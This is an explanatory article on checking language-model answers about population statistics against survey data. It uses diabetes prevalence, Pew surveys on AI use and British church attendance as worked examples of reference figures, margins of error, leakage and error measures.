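# Language models as sources of population facts, and how to check their answers against survey data

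## Population facts, and three ways to ask a model for them

A population fact is a number that describes a defined group of people at a defined time, such as the share of US adults who have diabetes, the average income of Norwegian households or the percentage of British voters who trust the police. Governments, universities and polling firms produce these numbers by counting people or by questioning a sample of them. More recently, people have begun asking large language models, which are programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that write text in reply to text. Some researchers and companies also have a model answer a questionnaire many times, playing people who are described to it, and tally the replies as if they came from a survey. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, notes for a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) reported several start-ups and hundreds of papers based on this idea,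 and could not see why anyone thought it was a good one.

A model asked for a population fact will nearly always give a percentage. To check it, someone has to know which percentage it should match. A population fact specifies a group, a quantity, a date and a definition of what counts, and changing any of these can change the correct number.

The question "what share of US adults has diabetes?" has at least two correct answers, depending on whether undiagnosed cases count. Gwira, Fryar and Gu (2024) reported both diagnosed and undiagnosed cases in *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults*. They used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey whose staff interview people at home and then take blood samples in mobile examination centers. Between August 2021 and August 2023, 11.3% of adults aged 20 and over said that a doctor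 or other health professional had told them, other than during pregnancy, that they had diabetes. Another 4.5% reported no diagnosis but had a fasting glucose of at least 126 milligrams per deciliter or a hemoglobin A1c (a marker of average blood sugar over recent months) of at least 6.5%, the thresholds for diabetes. Counting both groups, 15.8% of adults had diabetes.

The age range matters as much. By the wider definition, the share was 3.6% among people aged 20 to 39, 17.7% at ages 40 to 59 and 27.3% from 60 up. Including children lowers the figure further. The *National Diabetes Statistics Report*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, put the 2021 share at 14.7% of adults but 11.6% of all Americans. Of the 38.4 million people with diabetes, 38.1 million were adults, so including children adds many people to the population but few to the number with diabetes.

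Statisticians also publish age-adjusted figures, which show what the share would be if the population had the age mix of a standard year. These help in comparing decades, because an aging country would otherwise seem to be getting sicker even if the risk at each age had not changed. But the age-adjusted counterpart of 15.8% is 14.3%, which is not the share of any actual group of Americans.

Specialists can miss these details too. *Geographic and Sociodemographic Patterns in Prevalence of Diagnosed Diabetes, US, 2021–2024* (Yell, Asiedu-Danso and colleagues, 2026) opens by stating that 11.3% of the US population had diagnosed diabetes, citing Gwira and colleagues. That figure is for adults aged 20 and over. The CDC's 2021 figure for the whole population was 8.9%.

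| Group | What counts as diabetes | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults 20+ | Diagnosis or blood test | Aug 2021–Aug 2023 | 15.8% | Gwira and colleagues |
| Adults 20+, age-adjusted | Diagnosis or blood test | Aug 2021–Aug 2023 | 14.3% | Gwira and colleagues |
| Adults 20+ | Diagnosis only | Aug 2021–Aug 2023 | 11.3% | Gwira and colleagues |
| Adults 18+ | Diagnosis only | 2021–2024 | 9.8% | Yell and colleagues |
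| All ages | Diagnosis or blood test | 2021 | 11.6% | CDC |
| All ages | Diagnosis only | 2021 | 8.9% | CDC |

The share of adults "told by a doctor" that they have diabetes also depends on which answers count as a yes. *Adults Who Report Ever Being Told by a Doctor*, a table from the US health policy organization KFF, gives 12.5% for 2024, with separate columns for people who had diabetes only in pregnancy (0.8%) and people whose doctors called them borderline (2.6%). Counting all three groups as a yes would give 16.0%, which is very close to the 15.8% based on blood tests, although the two figures measure different things.

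When a population fact is about opinions, its definition is mostly the wording of the survey question. Recht points out that the percentage of voters who would choose a candidate today is much less real than a count of ballots, because no tally of it exists outside the poll.

### How people become a percentage

The most direct method is a census, which tries to collect data from everyone in the group. The Census Bureau's *Glossary* defines it as a sample with a 100 percent sampling rate. US census forms have no question about diabetes, but the CDC multiplies survey percentages by population counts to estimate how many people have it. The CDC calculated the 38.1 million adults above by multiplying a percentage from 2017 to early 2020 by the July 2021 population.

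Most population facts about health, behavior or opinion come instead from sample surveys. Researchers choose some people at random, question or examine them, and use the results to estimate the figure for the whole population. The 15.8% figure comes from a sample of 2,938 adults.

Those adults count unequally because each has a survey weight, which the CDC defines as the number of people in the population whom that person represents. *Weighting*, an online statistics chapter, lists real weights from the 2015–2016 round of NHANES. A 62-year-old respondent represented about 134,700 people, and a 53-year-old represented about 24,300. If the first had diabetes and the second did not, the share with diabetes would be 50% unweighted and 85% weighted.

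Surveys need weights because a sample never exactly matches the population. Survey designers recruit extra members of some groups to have enough to analyze, and some people refuse to take part. In the 2021–2023 data, 47% of participants were 60 or older, compared with roughly a third of US adults. Applying the published diabetes rate for each age group to the unweighted sample gives an overall rate of about 19%, which is three percentage points too high, and the weights correct that error.

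They cannot remove sampling error, the difference between a survey result and the true value that arises because only some people took part. Another 2,938 adults, chosen in the same way, would have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, here 13.6% to 18.2%. If they repeated the survey many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Larger samples give narrower intervals. Yell and colleagues had 119,160 respondents from another government survey, the National Health Interview Survey, and an interval of 9.5% to 10.0%.

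The table gives the diagnosed share as 11.3% in one survey and 9.8% in the other. The second survey includes 18- and 19-year-olds, who rarely have diabetes, but this lowers its figure by only a few tenths of a point. Chance could account for the rest of the gap, because the 11.3% comes from the smaller survey and its confidence interval runs from 9.3% to 13.5%. The gap could also reflect differences in survey method, or respondents who forget, misunderstand or decline to answer, and a confidence interval doesn't cover these sources of error.

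The third source is administrative records, which an agency or company keeps to run a program. Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays doctors' claims, and each claim names a condition. In the Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Medicare Chronic Condition Counts* (2024), 26.4% of 28.6 million people in the traditional fee-for-service program had diabetes in 2022. The data include everyone in that program, so there is no sampling error. But a person is counted as having diabetes only if a claim for it arrived within a set period of one to two years. Recent claims may also be missing, so CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, treated the 2022 results in its *Diabetes Disparities in Medicare Fee-For-Service Enrollees* (2024) as preliminary.

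A survey of Medicare members gives a higher figure, with 32% reporting that they had ever been diagnosed with diabetes (CMS, *2023 Diabetes Prevalence and Self-management Among Medicare Beneficiaries Living in the Community*, 2025). The two figures differ in year, group and definition, so neither refutes the other. The Census Bureau (2002) likened comparing surveys and records whose concepts only seem alike to comparing apples and oranges.

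### How a language model produces a number

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "the share of US adults with diabetes is", a model might give high probability to "about", some to "11" and almost none to "purple".

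These are probabilities of words, which don't necessarily match shares of people. To test whether they do, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, asked models questions about described people and compared the probability of each answer with its share in survey data. They could read the probability of "yes" directly if a model's internal values were public. If a company kept those values private, they could ask the same question many times and count the answers.

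The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal values until it predicts a very large body of text well. The date when that text ends is called the training cutoff. Gwira and colleagues published the 15.8% figure in November 2024. A model whose training text ended that summer could not have learned it, and might give the CDC's older 14.7% as current. National totals also go out of date. The American Diabetes Association's *Statistics About Diabetes*, which draws on a CDC update of January 2026, reports that 40.1 million Americans have diabetes, up from 38.4 million in the earlier CDC report.

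Developers usually train a model further so that it follows instructions and gives answers people find helpful. This training also changes the model's word probabilities. A model that has learned to give the single best answer may reply "no" every time to a question that one in five people would answer "yes".

Many products also let the model search the web, which adds the text of the pages it finds to the model's input before it answers. A search can get past the cutoff, but the answer then depends on the page, and a model could copy a page accurately and still mislead. HealthDay's *U.S. Diabetes Rates Rise to Nearly 1 in 6 Adults*, reporting the work of Gwira and colleagues, gives 3.6% for adults under 40 and 12.1% and 20.5% for the older groups in the same sentence, although only the first figure includes people identified solely by a blood test. PhillyVoice's *Nearly 1 in 6 U.S. adults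 now has diabetes, CDC says* (2024) compares an unadjusted 15.8% with an age-adjusted 9.7% for 1999–2000, which makes the rise look larger than the age-adjusted rise from 9.7% to 14.3%.

### The same question in three forms

The first form asks the model to recall a published figure: "According to the National Center for Health Statistics, what percentage of US adults aged 20 and over had diabetes, diagnosed or undiagnosed, in August 2021–August 2023?" The right answer is 15.8%. An answer of 14.7% is close but wrong, because it comes from another survey period. To answer correctly, the model needs the figure in its training text or search results, along with the group, date and definition it applies to, but it doesn't need to understand diabetes.

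In estimation, the user asks for the model's own judgment, whether or not a figure exists: "What is your best estimate of the percentage of US adults aged 20 and over who have diabetes, including those who do not know it?" Here 14.7% would be a good answer, because answers are judged by how close they are to the truth. Estimation is most useful where no published number exists. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a 45-year-old woman, a non-smoker with a body mass index of 29, who asks how likely she is to have diabetes. To answer well, the model needs a sense of how diabetes varies with age, sex and weight, and how those influences combine. But a model can also answer an estimation question from memory, so a good answer on the national share may reveal little about how well it would estimate the woman's risk.

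In the third form, the researcher asks the model to answer as one person at a time, without mentioning a percentage. The researcher describes the person ("You are a 62-year-old man in rural Ohio who left school at 18") and asks whether a doctor or other health professional has ever told him that he has diabetes, to be answered yes or no. After a thousand such descriptions, the share of yes answers is the result. These simulated respondents are also called silicon samples or synthetic samples.

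For that share to be right, the descriptions have to match the population's real mix of ages, places and so on, or be weighted to correct the mix. The answers also have to vary among people who share a description. In the NHANES data, 20.5% of adults aged 60 and over reported a diagnosis, and the percentages were lower in younger groups. If the model gave each simulated person the most likely answer for their age, they would all say no, and the tally would be 0% instead of 11.3%, however many people were simulated. Recht describes a milder form of this problem in the research literature, where simulated answers can match the survey percentages for a category of people but show no diversity within it.

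A real person with undiagnosed diabetes answers no on the questionnaire, and a simulated person should too. The correct target for this method is therefore the 11.3%, because measuring the 15.8% requires a blood test.

Hallucination and averaging can make the answers unreliable. Hallucination means stating a specific figure or source as fact without a basis for it. Averaging means answering a question about a person or subgroup with what is typical of a larger group, which hides real variation.

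Checking starts with a reference figure, which is the survey result or official statistic that the model's answer should match. The checker then sets an error measure and a pass mark before looking at the answer. Recalled figures, estimates and simulated respondents each have their own test. For simulated respondents, the checker tests the topline (the result for the whole population) first, then the individuals and the links between their answers. If a figure fails, the checker finds out whether the model hallucinated it or averaged away real differences, then corrects it with a small sample of real people.

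## Choosing the survey or official figure to check against

The six diabetes figures in the table above run from 8.9% to 15.8%, and any answer in that range is within 1.4 percentage points of at least one of them. Someone who asks a model first and then looks for a statistic will therefore nearly always find one close to the model's answer. To avoid this, the checker chooses the reference figure before asking the model and records the figure's population, definition, question wording, answer options, interview mode (online, by phone or face to face), date and weighting.

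Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the questions and results of a survey about AI that Pew, a US research organization, ran in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, explain how Pew ran it. One result is that 20% of US adults use AI chatbots to get medical advice. A record for that figure could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
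| Population | Adults 18+ living in the US, outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes |
| Definition | Ever uses a chatbot to get medical advice; people who don't use chatbots count as no |
| Wording | "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", with medical advice as one item |
| Answer options | Yes, I do; No, I do not |
| Mode | 4,930 people online, 189 by phone |
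| Date | February 17–23, 2026; published June 17 |
| Weighting | Weights match the sample to population benchmarks |

Among chatbot users, the share is 42%. A checker who asks about US adults but compares the answer with 42% would mark a correct answer as 22 points too low. The population a survey covers can also change between rounds. In 2024 the research institute NatCen extended its British Social Attitudes survey to 16- and 17-year-olds and to Northern Ireland. NatCen's *No revival in sight* leaves both groups out of its trends so that the figures for every year describe adults in Great Britain.

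A small change in a survey question's wording can change what it measures. In August 2024, 33% of US adults told Pew that they had ever used a chatbot. In February 2026, Pew asked whether people ever use one, and 49% said yes. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would answer yes to the old question and probably no to the new one, so the 16-point rise is not a reliable measure of growth in chatbot use.

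Pew also changed its question on how much people have heard about AI. Earlier versions began by explaining that AI learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures, but the 2026 version left this out. The share answering "a lot" rose seven points from each survey to the next between December 2022 (26%) and June 2025 (47%), then only one point, to 48%, in 2026. The rise may have stopped, or the new wording may have hidden it, and we can't tell which from these data. Simulated respondents should get the 2026 wording if their answers will be compared with the 2026 results.

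The model and the survey respondents should get the same answer options. When Pew asked whether people ever read the AI summaries above search results, 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% chose "not sure". If the model can only answer yes or no, 60% is the wrong figure to check against. Dropping the unsure people gives 67%, but that assumes they would have split like everyone else. On many questions, Pew also reverses the order of the options for some respondents, because people who aren't paying attention tend to pick whatever comes first.

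Changes of interview mode are harder to allow for. NatCen interviewed people face to face until 2020, and since then most have answered online. Among Christians who were neither Anglican nor Catholic, the share attending services weekly fell from 21% in 2019 to 14% in 2020. The pandemic closed churches that year and probably explains much of the drop. But people also tend to claim more churchgoing to an interviewer than on a web form, so the move online that same year may explain some of it.

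Dates matter most for figures that change fast. Pew found that 18% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT as of July 2023, 23% as of early 2024 and 34% as of early 2025. In February 2026, 44% said they use it, though the question had changed from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use". An answer of 34% would have been right in early 2025 but ten points too low a year later.

Published percentages normally include the survey weights, but anyone calculating a figure from the raw data has to apply them. Pew invited every non-Hispanic Asian member of its panel, so an unweighted count would overrepresent them. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models estimate statistics, takes some of its reference figures from NHANES. Its published procedure averages the matching rows without a weighting step. If no weights were applied, those figures describe the people in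 the sample rather than US adults.

### Margin of error

Even a perfectly matched survey leaves some uncertainty about the true figure. For a percentage, the 95% margin of error, which is half the width of the confidence interval, is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( deff × p(1 − p) / n )

Here n is the number of respondents and p is the percentage written as a proportion, so 20% is 0.2. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so pollsters usually quote the margin for a 50% result.

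The design effect, deff, is the variance of an estimate under the survey's actual design divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. It equals 1 for a simple random sample. Weighting usually raises it, because a few people with large weights can shift the result. Pew Research Center found that adjusting a sample on more variables usually widens the margin of error. Interviewing people in clusters also raises the design effect, because neighbors tend to resemble each other.

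Pew's AI survey had 5,119 respondents. With a proportion (p) of 0.5 and a design effect (deff) of 1, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.25 / 5,119), or 1.37 percentage points. Gottfried and colleagues report 1.6 points, which is 1.17 times as large. The margin is proportional to the square root of deff, so the survey's design effect is 1.17 squared, or about 1.4. Dividing 5,119 by 1.4 gives an effective sample size of about 3,700, meaning the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

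If the same design effect applies to the question about medical advice, the 20% has a margin of 1.3 points, so an answer of 21% is consistent with the survey. The design effect can be much larger. The 15.8% diabetes figure has a confidence interval of about 2.3 points either side, which by the same arithmetic implies a design effect of about 3. NHANES examines people in a limited number of places, and its 2,938 adults give about as much precision as 1,000 chosen independently.

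### Errors that the margin leaves out

The formula for the margin of error covers only sampling error. In Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric". Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls that found a historical margin of 6 to 7 points, about twice the usual 3.

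Very large samples can make this worse, because they look precise. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compares two online surveys with the CDC's count of US adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, but by May 2021 the survey's figure was 17 points too high. The other, a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a week, was 14 points too high.

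Nonresponse can cause errors of this kind. Of the 5,854 people Pew invited to its AI survey, 87% took part. All of them had already joined Pew's panel, a group of people who agree to answer surveys regularly. The response rate falls to 3% when it also counts people who refused to join the panel or later dropped out. The low rate causes little error if the missing people would have answered like respondents who share their age, education and other weighted traits. The survey can't show whether they would have, and the doubt is greater for questions about technology because 96% of respondents answered online.

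Some people also give false answers. In a survey shortly after the 2024 US presidential election, 84% of people who said they were registered voters reported having voted. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compares this with a better estimate of about 77%, from a Pew survey in which researchers checked respondents against voting records. Nonresponse may explain part of the gap, since people who skip elections may also skip surveys.

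That survey was an opt-in poll, meaning people signed themselves up, usually for small rewards, rather than being chosen at random. Such polls attract bogus respondents, who click through without trying to answer truthfully. Mercer asked the 11,114 participants about four things almost certainly none of them had done. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist. Overall, 18% said yes to at least one of the four.

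Bogus answers can distort ordinary questions as well. The option that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally was chosen by 43% of respondents when it was listed first and 34% when it was listed second. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut this nine-point gap to four points.

Removing bogus respondents made the survey's estimate of the election result less accurate. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48% each, and Trump's true share was two points higher. Screening with trap questions gave Harris a 3-point lead, and an automated screening service gave her a 6-point lead. Many bogus respondents had said they voted for Trump, apparently because he won, and their answers had hidden a surplus of Harris voters among the genuine respondents. The unscreened figure was nearly right because these two errors canceled out, so its accuracy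 is no reason to trust the same sample on another question.

A British case shows how hard it is to detect fraudulent survey responses from outside the polling firm. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, the Bible Society claimed in April 2025 that the share of people in England and Wales attending church at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12%. Lamb reported for CNN that YouGov had surveyed 13,146 adults for the later figure, which made the sampling margin only about 0.6 points. The charity spent three months checking for problems such as weighting and sampling error, but The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* reports that it had no access to YouGov's fraud checks. In 2026 YouGov found apparently fraudulent responses, and the charity withdrew the report. British Social Attitudes, which selects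 addresses at random, had instead shown weekly attendance at Christian services falling from 8% of adults in 2018 to 5% in 2025.

Mercer considers polls that recruit offline by random sampling generally immune to bogus respondents, and *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research* (Dutwin, 2026) also finds that random recruitment limits fraud. Random recruitment matters more now that people use AI to fake survey responses at scale, as Kennedy discusses in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026. Checking a model against a contaminated poll would mean comparing it partly with the output of other models. Some polls are entirely invented. Median Strategies, a little-known firm, admitted inventing surveys in Wisconsin and Los Angeles as a "short-term social experiment" (*Fake Surveys and Big Misses*, Campaigns & Elections, 2026).

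### Revisions and conflicting sources

Official figures can change after publication. In May 2025 the ONS, the UK's national statistics office, put net migration in 2024 at 431,000. In November it revised this to 345,000, mostly because it changed its estimate of how many British people had left the country. Its first estimate, 77,000, came from a survey of travelers that included very few of them. Its new estimate, based on tax, benefit and local authority records, was 257,000.

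A model that gives 431,000 is repeating a real but outdated figure, so the checker should record the release date along with the number. Recent figures are the most likely to change. In *Long-term international migration, provisional*, from November 2026, ONS gave a provisional figure of 77,000 for net migration in the year to June 2026. It cautioned that the British part relies on a longer projection than usual and is more open to revision.

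Good surveys can also disagree. A 2024 Pew survey found that 50% of Christians aged 18 to 34 attended a service at least once a month, but British Social Attitudes gave 26% for the same year. The British survey had 193 people in that group, so its margin of error is at least 6 points, which is far too small to explain a 24-point gap. Averaging the two would produce a number that neither survey supports. It is better to choose one source in advance, name it in any recall question and use the other to indicate how uncertain the figure is. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' knowledge of African statistics, assigned each indicator to a single source for this reason.

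### When a survey is too weak

The US National Center for Health Statistics withholds a percentage as too unreliable to publish if the sample, or the effective sample, has fewer than 30 people, according to a presentation for the FCSM, a federal committee on statistical methods. Under its standard, it also checks the width of the confidence interval, both in percentage points and relative to the estimate.

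Checking a model needs a larger sample than that. With an effective sample of 30, a result of 50% has a margin of about 18 points, so model answers of 35% and 65% would both be compatible with it. With Pew's design effect of 1.4, a margin of 3 points requires about 1,500 respondents, and a margin of 1 point requires more than 13,000. Each subgroup the checker wants to test needs its own sample of this size.

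Estimates for small subgroups can also change sharply from year to year. In British Social Attitudes, weekly attendance among people of non-Christian religions was 26% in 2023, 39% in 2024 (206 people) and 23% in 2025 (254 people). A model's answer of 24% would look 15 points too low against the 2024 figure alone, even though it is close to the 2023 and 2025 figures. Combining several years gives a steadier reference if the true share hasn't changed much.

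A large sample doesn't make up for recruiting the wrong people. An opt-in poll is a poor reference for rare behaviors, because a few percent of bogus yes answers can outnumber the real ones. It is also a poor reference for young and Hispanic Americans, because bogus respondents often claim to belong to those groups. In an earlier Pew study that Mercer cites, errors for these groups were nearly twice as large as for the whole population. A poll is also unsuitable if its question wording or recruitment method isn't public. If no survey is good enough, the model's answer remains untested.

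### Leakage

If the reference figure was in the model's training data or search results, a test of estimation or simulated respondents measures memory instead. This problem, called leakage, doesn't affect recall tests, in which the model is supposed to have seen the figure. Testers can seldom rule out leakage completely. Afolabi and colleagues could not rule it out for official statistics, which are public, even though the models they tested got most African ones wrong.

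One safeguard is to test models against unpublished results. Pew finished its AI survey on February 23, 2026 and released the results on June 17, so in between, its staff could have tested models on questions whose answers weren't yet online. But the answers to an earlier round of the same question may be public, or another pollster may have asked something similar. Elections such as the 2026 US Senate races also have no published results until officials count the votes, although polls already indicate much of the outcome. Once the results are published, other researchers can't repeat the test on newer models under the same conditions.

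Another guard is to choose questions that pollsters asked after the model's training cutoff. This keeps out the exact result, but opinion often changes slowly. Pew asked in August 2024 and again in February 2026 how much confidence people had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly:

| Answer | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 6% | 6% |
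| Some | 24% | 25% |
| Not too much | 39% | 38% |
| None | 20% | 21% |
| Not sure | 8% | 6% |

A model that had memorized the 2024 results could come within two points on every answer by repeating them. To test whether it can estimate, the checker needs questions on which opinion has changed, or a comparison with the old figures. Questions about future events also stop testing estimation once the outcomes enter the training data of later models.

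Renda and colleagues used rarely tabulated combinations of traits, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Nobody is likely to have published that number, but a model may get close by repeating the average weight of all adults, which it could have learned in training. To limit this, they kept only combinations that shifted the average by at least 5%, though they acknowledge that some leakage can still occur. Adding traits also shrinks the sample, so reference figures tend to be less reliable for less familiar combinations.

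Web search weakens all of these safeguards. A model with a 2025 cutoff can read Pew's 2026 results as soon as they are online, and even if a figure is unpublished, another pollster may have posted a similar one. For a rare combination of traits, a model that can also run code could download the public survey files and calculate the answer. That may be what a user wants, but it isn't estimation. Renda and colleagues tested their models without search. If a product doesn't let the checker turn search off, the checker can save the pages the model opened and exclude any answer for which one of them contained the reference figure or the data behind it.

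## Measuring the error and setting a pass mark

The error on a single percentage is the model's answer minus the survey result. If the survey result is 20% and the model's answer is 24%, the model is 4 points too high. But most survey questions have more than two answers, and a fair test covers many questions, so the checker has to combine many errors into one number. There are several ways to do this, and the choice can change which model scores best.

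Suppose a survey asks how much people trust the police, and 40% answer "not much", 35% "somewhat" and 25% "a lot". If the model's figures are 55%, 35% and 10%, its errors are +15, 0 and −15 percentage points.

### Six error measures

Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, whether they are too high or too low. Here it is (15 + 0 + 15) / 3, or 10 points. It is easy to explain, but the average can obscure one large error. A model that is 3 points off on each of ten questions has the same mean absolute error as a model that gets nine exactly right and misses the tenth by 30. Extra answer options can also lower it. If the survey had offered a fourth answer that nobody chose, and the model had given it 0%, the error would have dropped from 10 points to 7.5 with no improvement in the model.

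Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives large errors more weight. The checker squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives 12.2 points here. In the ten-question case, the model with many small errors has an RMSE of 3 points and the model with one large error has 9.5. Neither RMSE nor mean absolute error shows whether a model's answers are usually too high or too low. The checker measures that with the bias, which is the average of the errors with their signs left in.

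Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute errors, or 15 points. This means that 15% of the model's respondents would have to switch answers to match the survey. But the measure doesn't account for the order of the answers. If the model had given 55%, 20% and 25%, the distance would still be 15 points, although the only error would be in the split between "not much" and "somewhat".

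Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, accounts for how far people would have to move between answers. The checker adds up the shares, starting from the lowest answer, and compares the running totals, which are 40% and 75% in the survey and 55% and 90% for the model. The two 15-point gaps add up to 0.30 steps per person. The alternative answer of 55%, 20% and 25% would score only 0.15. This measure assumes all steps between neighbouring answers are equally large, and it makes no sense for answers without an order, such as political parties.

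Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares ratios instead of differences. For each answer, the checker divides the survey's share by the model's, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies it by the survey's share. The sum is:

0.40 × ln(0.40/0.55) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.35) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.10

KL divergence uses ratios, so it can pick up errors on rare answers that barely affect the other measures. But it has no everyday unit, doesn't account for the order of the answers, and changes to 0.08 if you swap the survey and the model in the formula. It is also infinite if the model gives 0% to an answer that even one person chose, which happens easily with a few dozen simulated respondents.

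Many researchers avoid these last two problems with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of figures with the midpoint between them and runs from 0 to 1. In the police example it is 0.03, which looks excellent even though the model put the share with a lot of trust at 10% instead of 25%. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison of models with human security experts. The models' answers looked close to the experts' by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most looked poor by a score based on chi-square, another measure of the gap between distributions.

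The variance ratio shows whether the model's answers are as spread out as people's. With the answers scored 1 to 3, the variance is 0.45 for the model and 0.63 for the survey, a ratio of 0.71. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers vary too little, but a ratio of 1 doesn't mean they are right. If the model had swapped the survey's shares for the first and last answers, giving 25%, 35% and 40%, the ratio would be exactly 1. The ratio can also be close to 1 when a model exaggerates the differences between groups and loses the variation within them.

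In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) show that which model does best depends on the measure. They gave four lower-cost models the profiles of more than 10,000 people from Eurobarometer, an EU survey, and compared the models' answers about AI with the people's real answers, on a scale from 1 to 4. For general attitudes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest RMSE for individuals, at 0.54 against 0.60 for GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1 mini had about half Claude's Wasserstein distance, and its answers had 85% of the real standard deviation (the square root of the variance), against 54% for Claude. On AI's effects at work, Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to the real standard deviation, at 97%, but it had the largest bias of the four, with an average 0.42 too low.

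Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found a correlation of only 0.47 between KL divergence and mean squared difference (the average of the squared errors before taking the root). Libovický also points out that both measures treat each question separately. The other measures here do too, so none of them can show whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the way people's answers are.

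### Baselines

An error of 15 points is hard to judge without knowing what a simple rule would have scored. The crudest rule is an even guess, which gives each of the three answers a third. In the police example, it beats the model on all six measures:

| Measure | Model | Even guess |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 10.0 points | 5.6 points |
| RMSE | 12.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Total variation distance | 15.0 points | 8.3 points |
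| KL divergence | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.30 steps | 0.15 steps |
| Variance ratio (1 is ideal) | 0.71 | 1.06 |

For subgroups, a better baseline is to give every group the figure for the whole population. A model that can't beat it adds no information about how the groups differ. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, in which people chose instant noodles under different conditions. The baseline repeated the pooled human distribution for every condition, and no model beat it on the quantity people bought. Some models matched the human averages well, but their distributions were still further from the human ones than the baseline was.

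If someone has asked the question before, the previous survey is often the hardest baseline to beat. Using Pew's 2024 results on confidence in AI companies to predict the 2026 results would have given a total variation distance of about 2.5 points. A model has more room to improve on the previous survey for figures that change fast, such as ChatGPT use.

When the checker has data on individuals, a simple statistical model that predicts their answers from characteristics such as age and education can serve as a baseline for the language model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four language models with such baselines on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. The best language model predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. A lookup table that gave each person the most common answer among people with similar demographics also got 58.9%, and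 a logistic regression got 62.2%. The researchers fitted the baselines on half of the respondents and tested them on people from the other half, because testing them on the answers they were fitted to would overstate their accuracy.

### Turning an error into a sample size

A small sample of real people is a useful baseline because it has a price. For a simple random sample, the typical error on a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the sample size that matches a model's RMSE is:

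n = p(1 − p) / RMSE²

A model with an RMSE of 5 points on questions where opinion is near 50% has an equivalent sample of 0.25/0.0025, or 100 people. (The 95% margin of error for 100 people is about twice the typical error, or 10 points.) If a team can question 200 people chosen at random, it will usually get a better answer from them than from the model. In the police example, averaging p(1 − p) over the three answers gives an equivalent sample of about 15 people for the model and 56 for the even guess. The RMSE should come from many questions, because one question gives only a rough figure.

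Simulating more respondents reduces random error but not bias. With k simulated respondents, the typical error is √(bias² + p(1 − p)/k), where p is the simulated share. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use the example of a true share of 40% and a model whose simulated respondents answer yes 60% of the time. By this formula, the typical error is 25 points with 10 simulated respondents, 21 with 100 and 20 with 10,000. A random sample of six real people would also have a typical error of 20 points. But anyone who treats the 10,000 simulated respondents as a random sample of the population will report 60% with a margin of error of 1 point.

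Huang and colleagues limit how many simulated answers go into the calculation. They take a set of similar questions with known human results, build a confidence interval for each from k simulated answers, and count how often the intervals miss the human result. They make each interval somewhat wider than the standard formula would. For a 95% interval, they choose the largest k at which no more than 2.5% of the intervals miss, provided that every smaller k also passes. They use 2.5% instead of 5% because the human results contain sampling error too. For yes-or-no questions, this k measures how many human respondents the model can stand in for. It applies to a new question only if that question resembles the ones in the set.

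### The noise floor

Even a model that gave the true percentages for the whole population would show some error, because the survey has sampling error. The model's error in that case is the noise floor. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) estimates it partly by splitting each group of at least 40 respondents into two random halves and calculating the total variation distance between them. Both halves come from the same population, so any difference is noise.

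For the police question, two halves of a 1,000-person random sample would typically differ by about 3.5 points. The noise floor for a model compared with the full sample is half that, about 1.8 points, because the full sample is twice as large as each half and only the survey result has sampling error. With 100 people, the floor is 5.6 points. A distance of 6 points would be a clear error against the full survey, but about what a perfect model would typically get against a subgroup of 100. Without this correction, models seem to do worse on small groups than they do.

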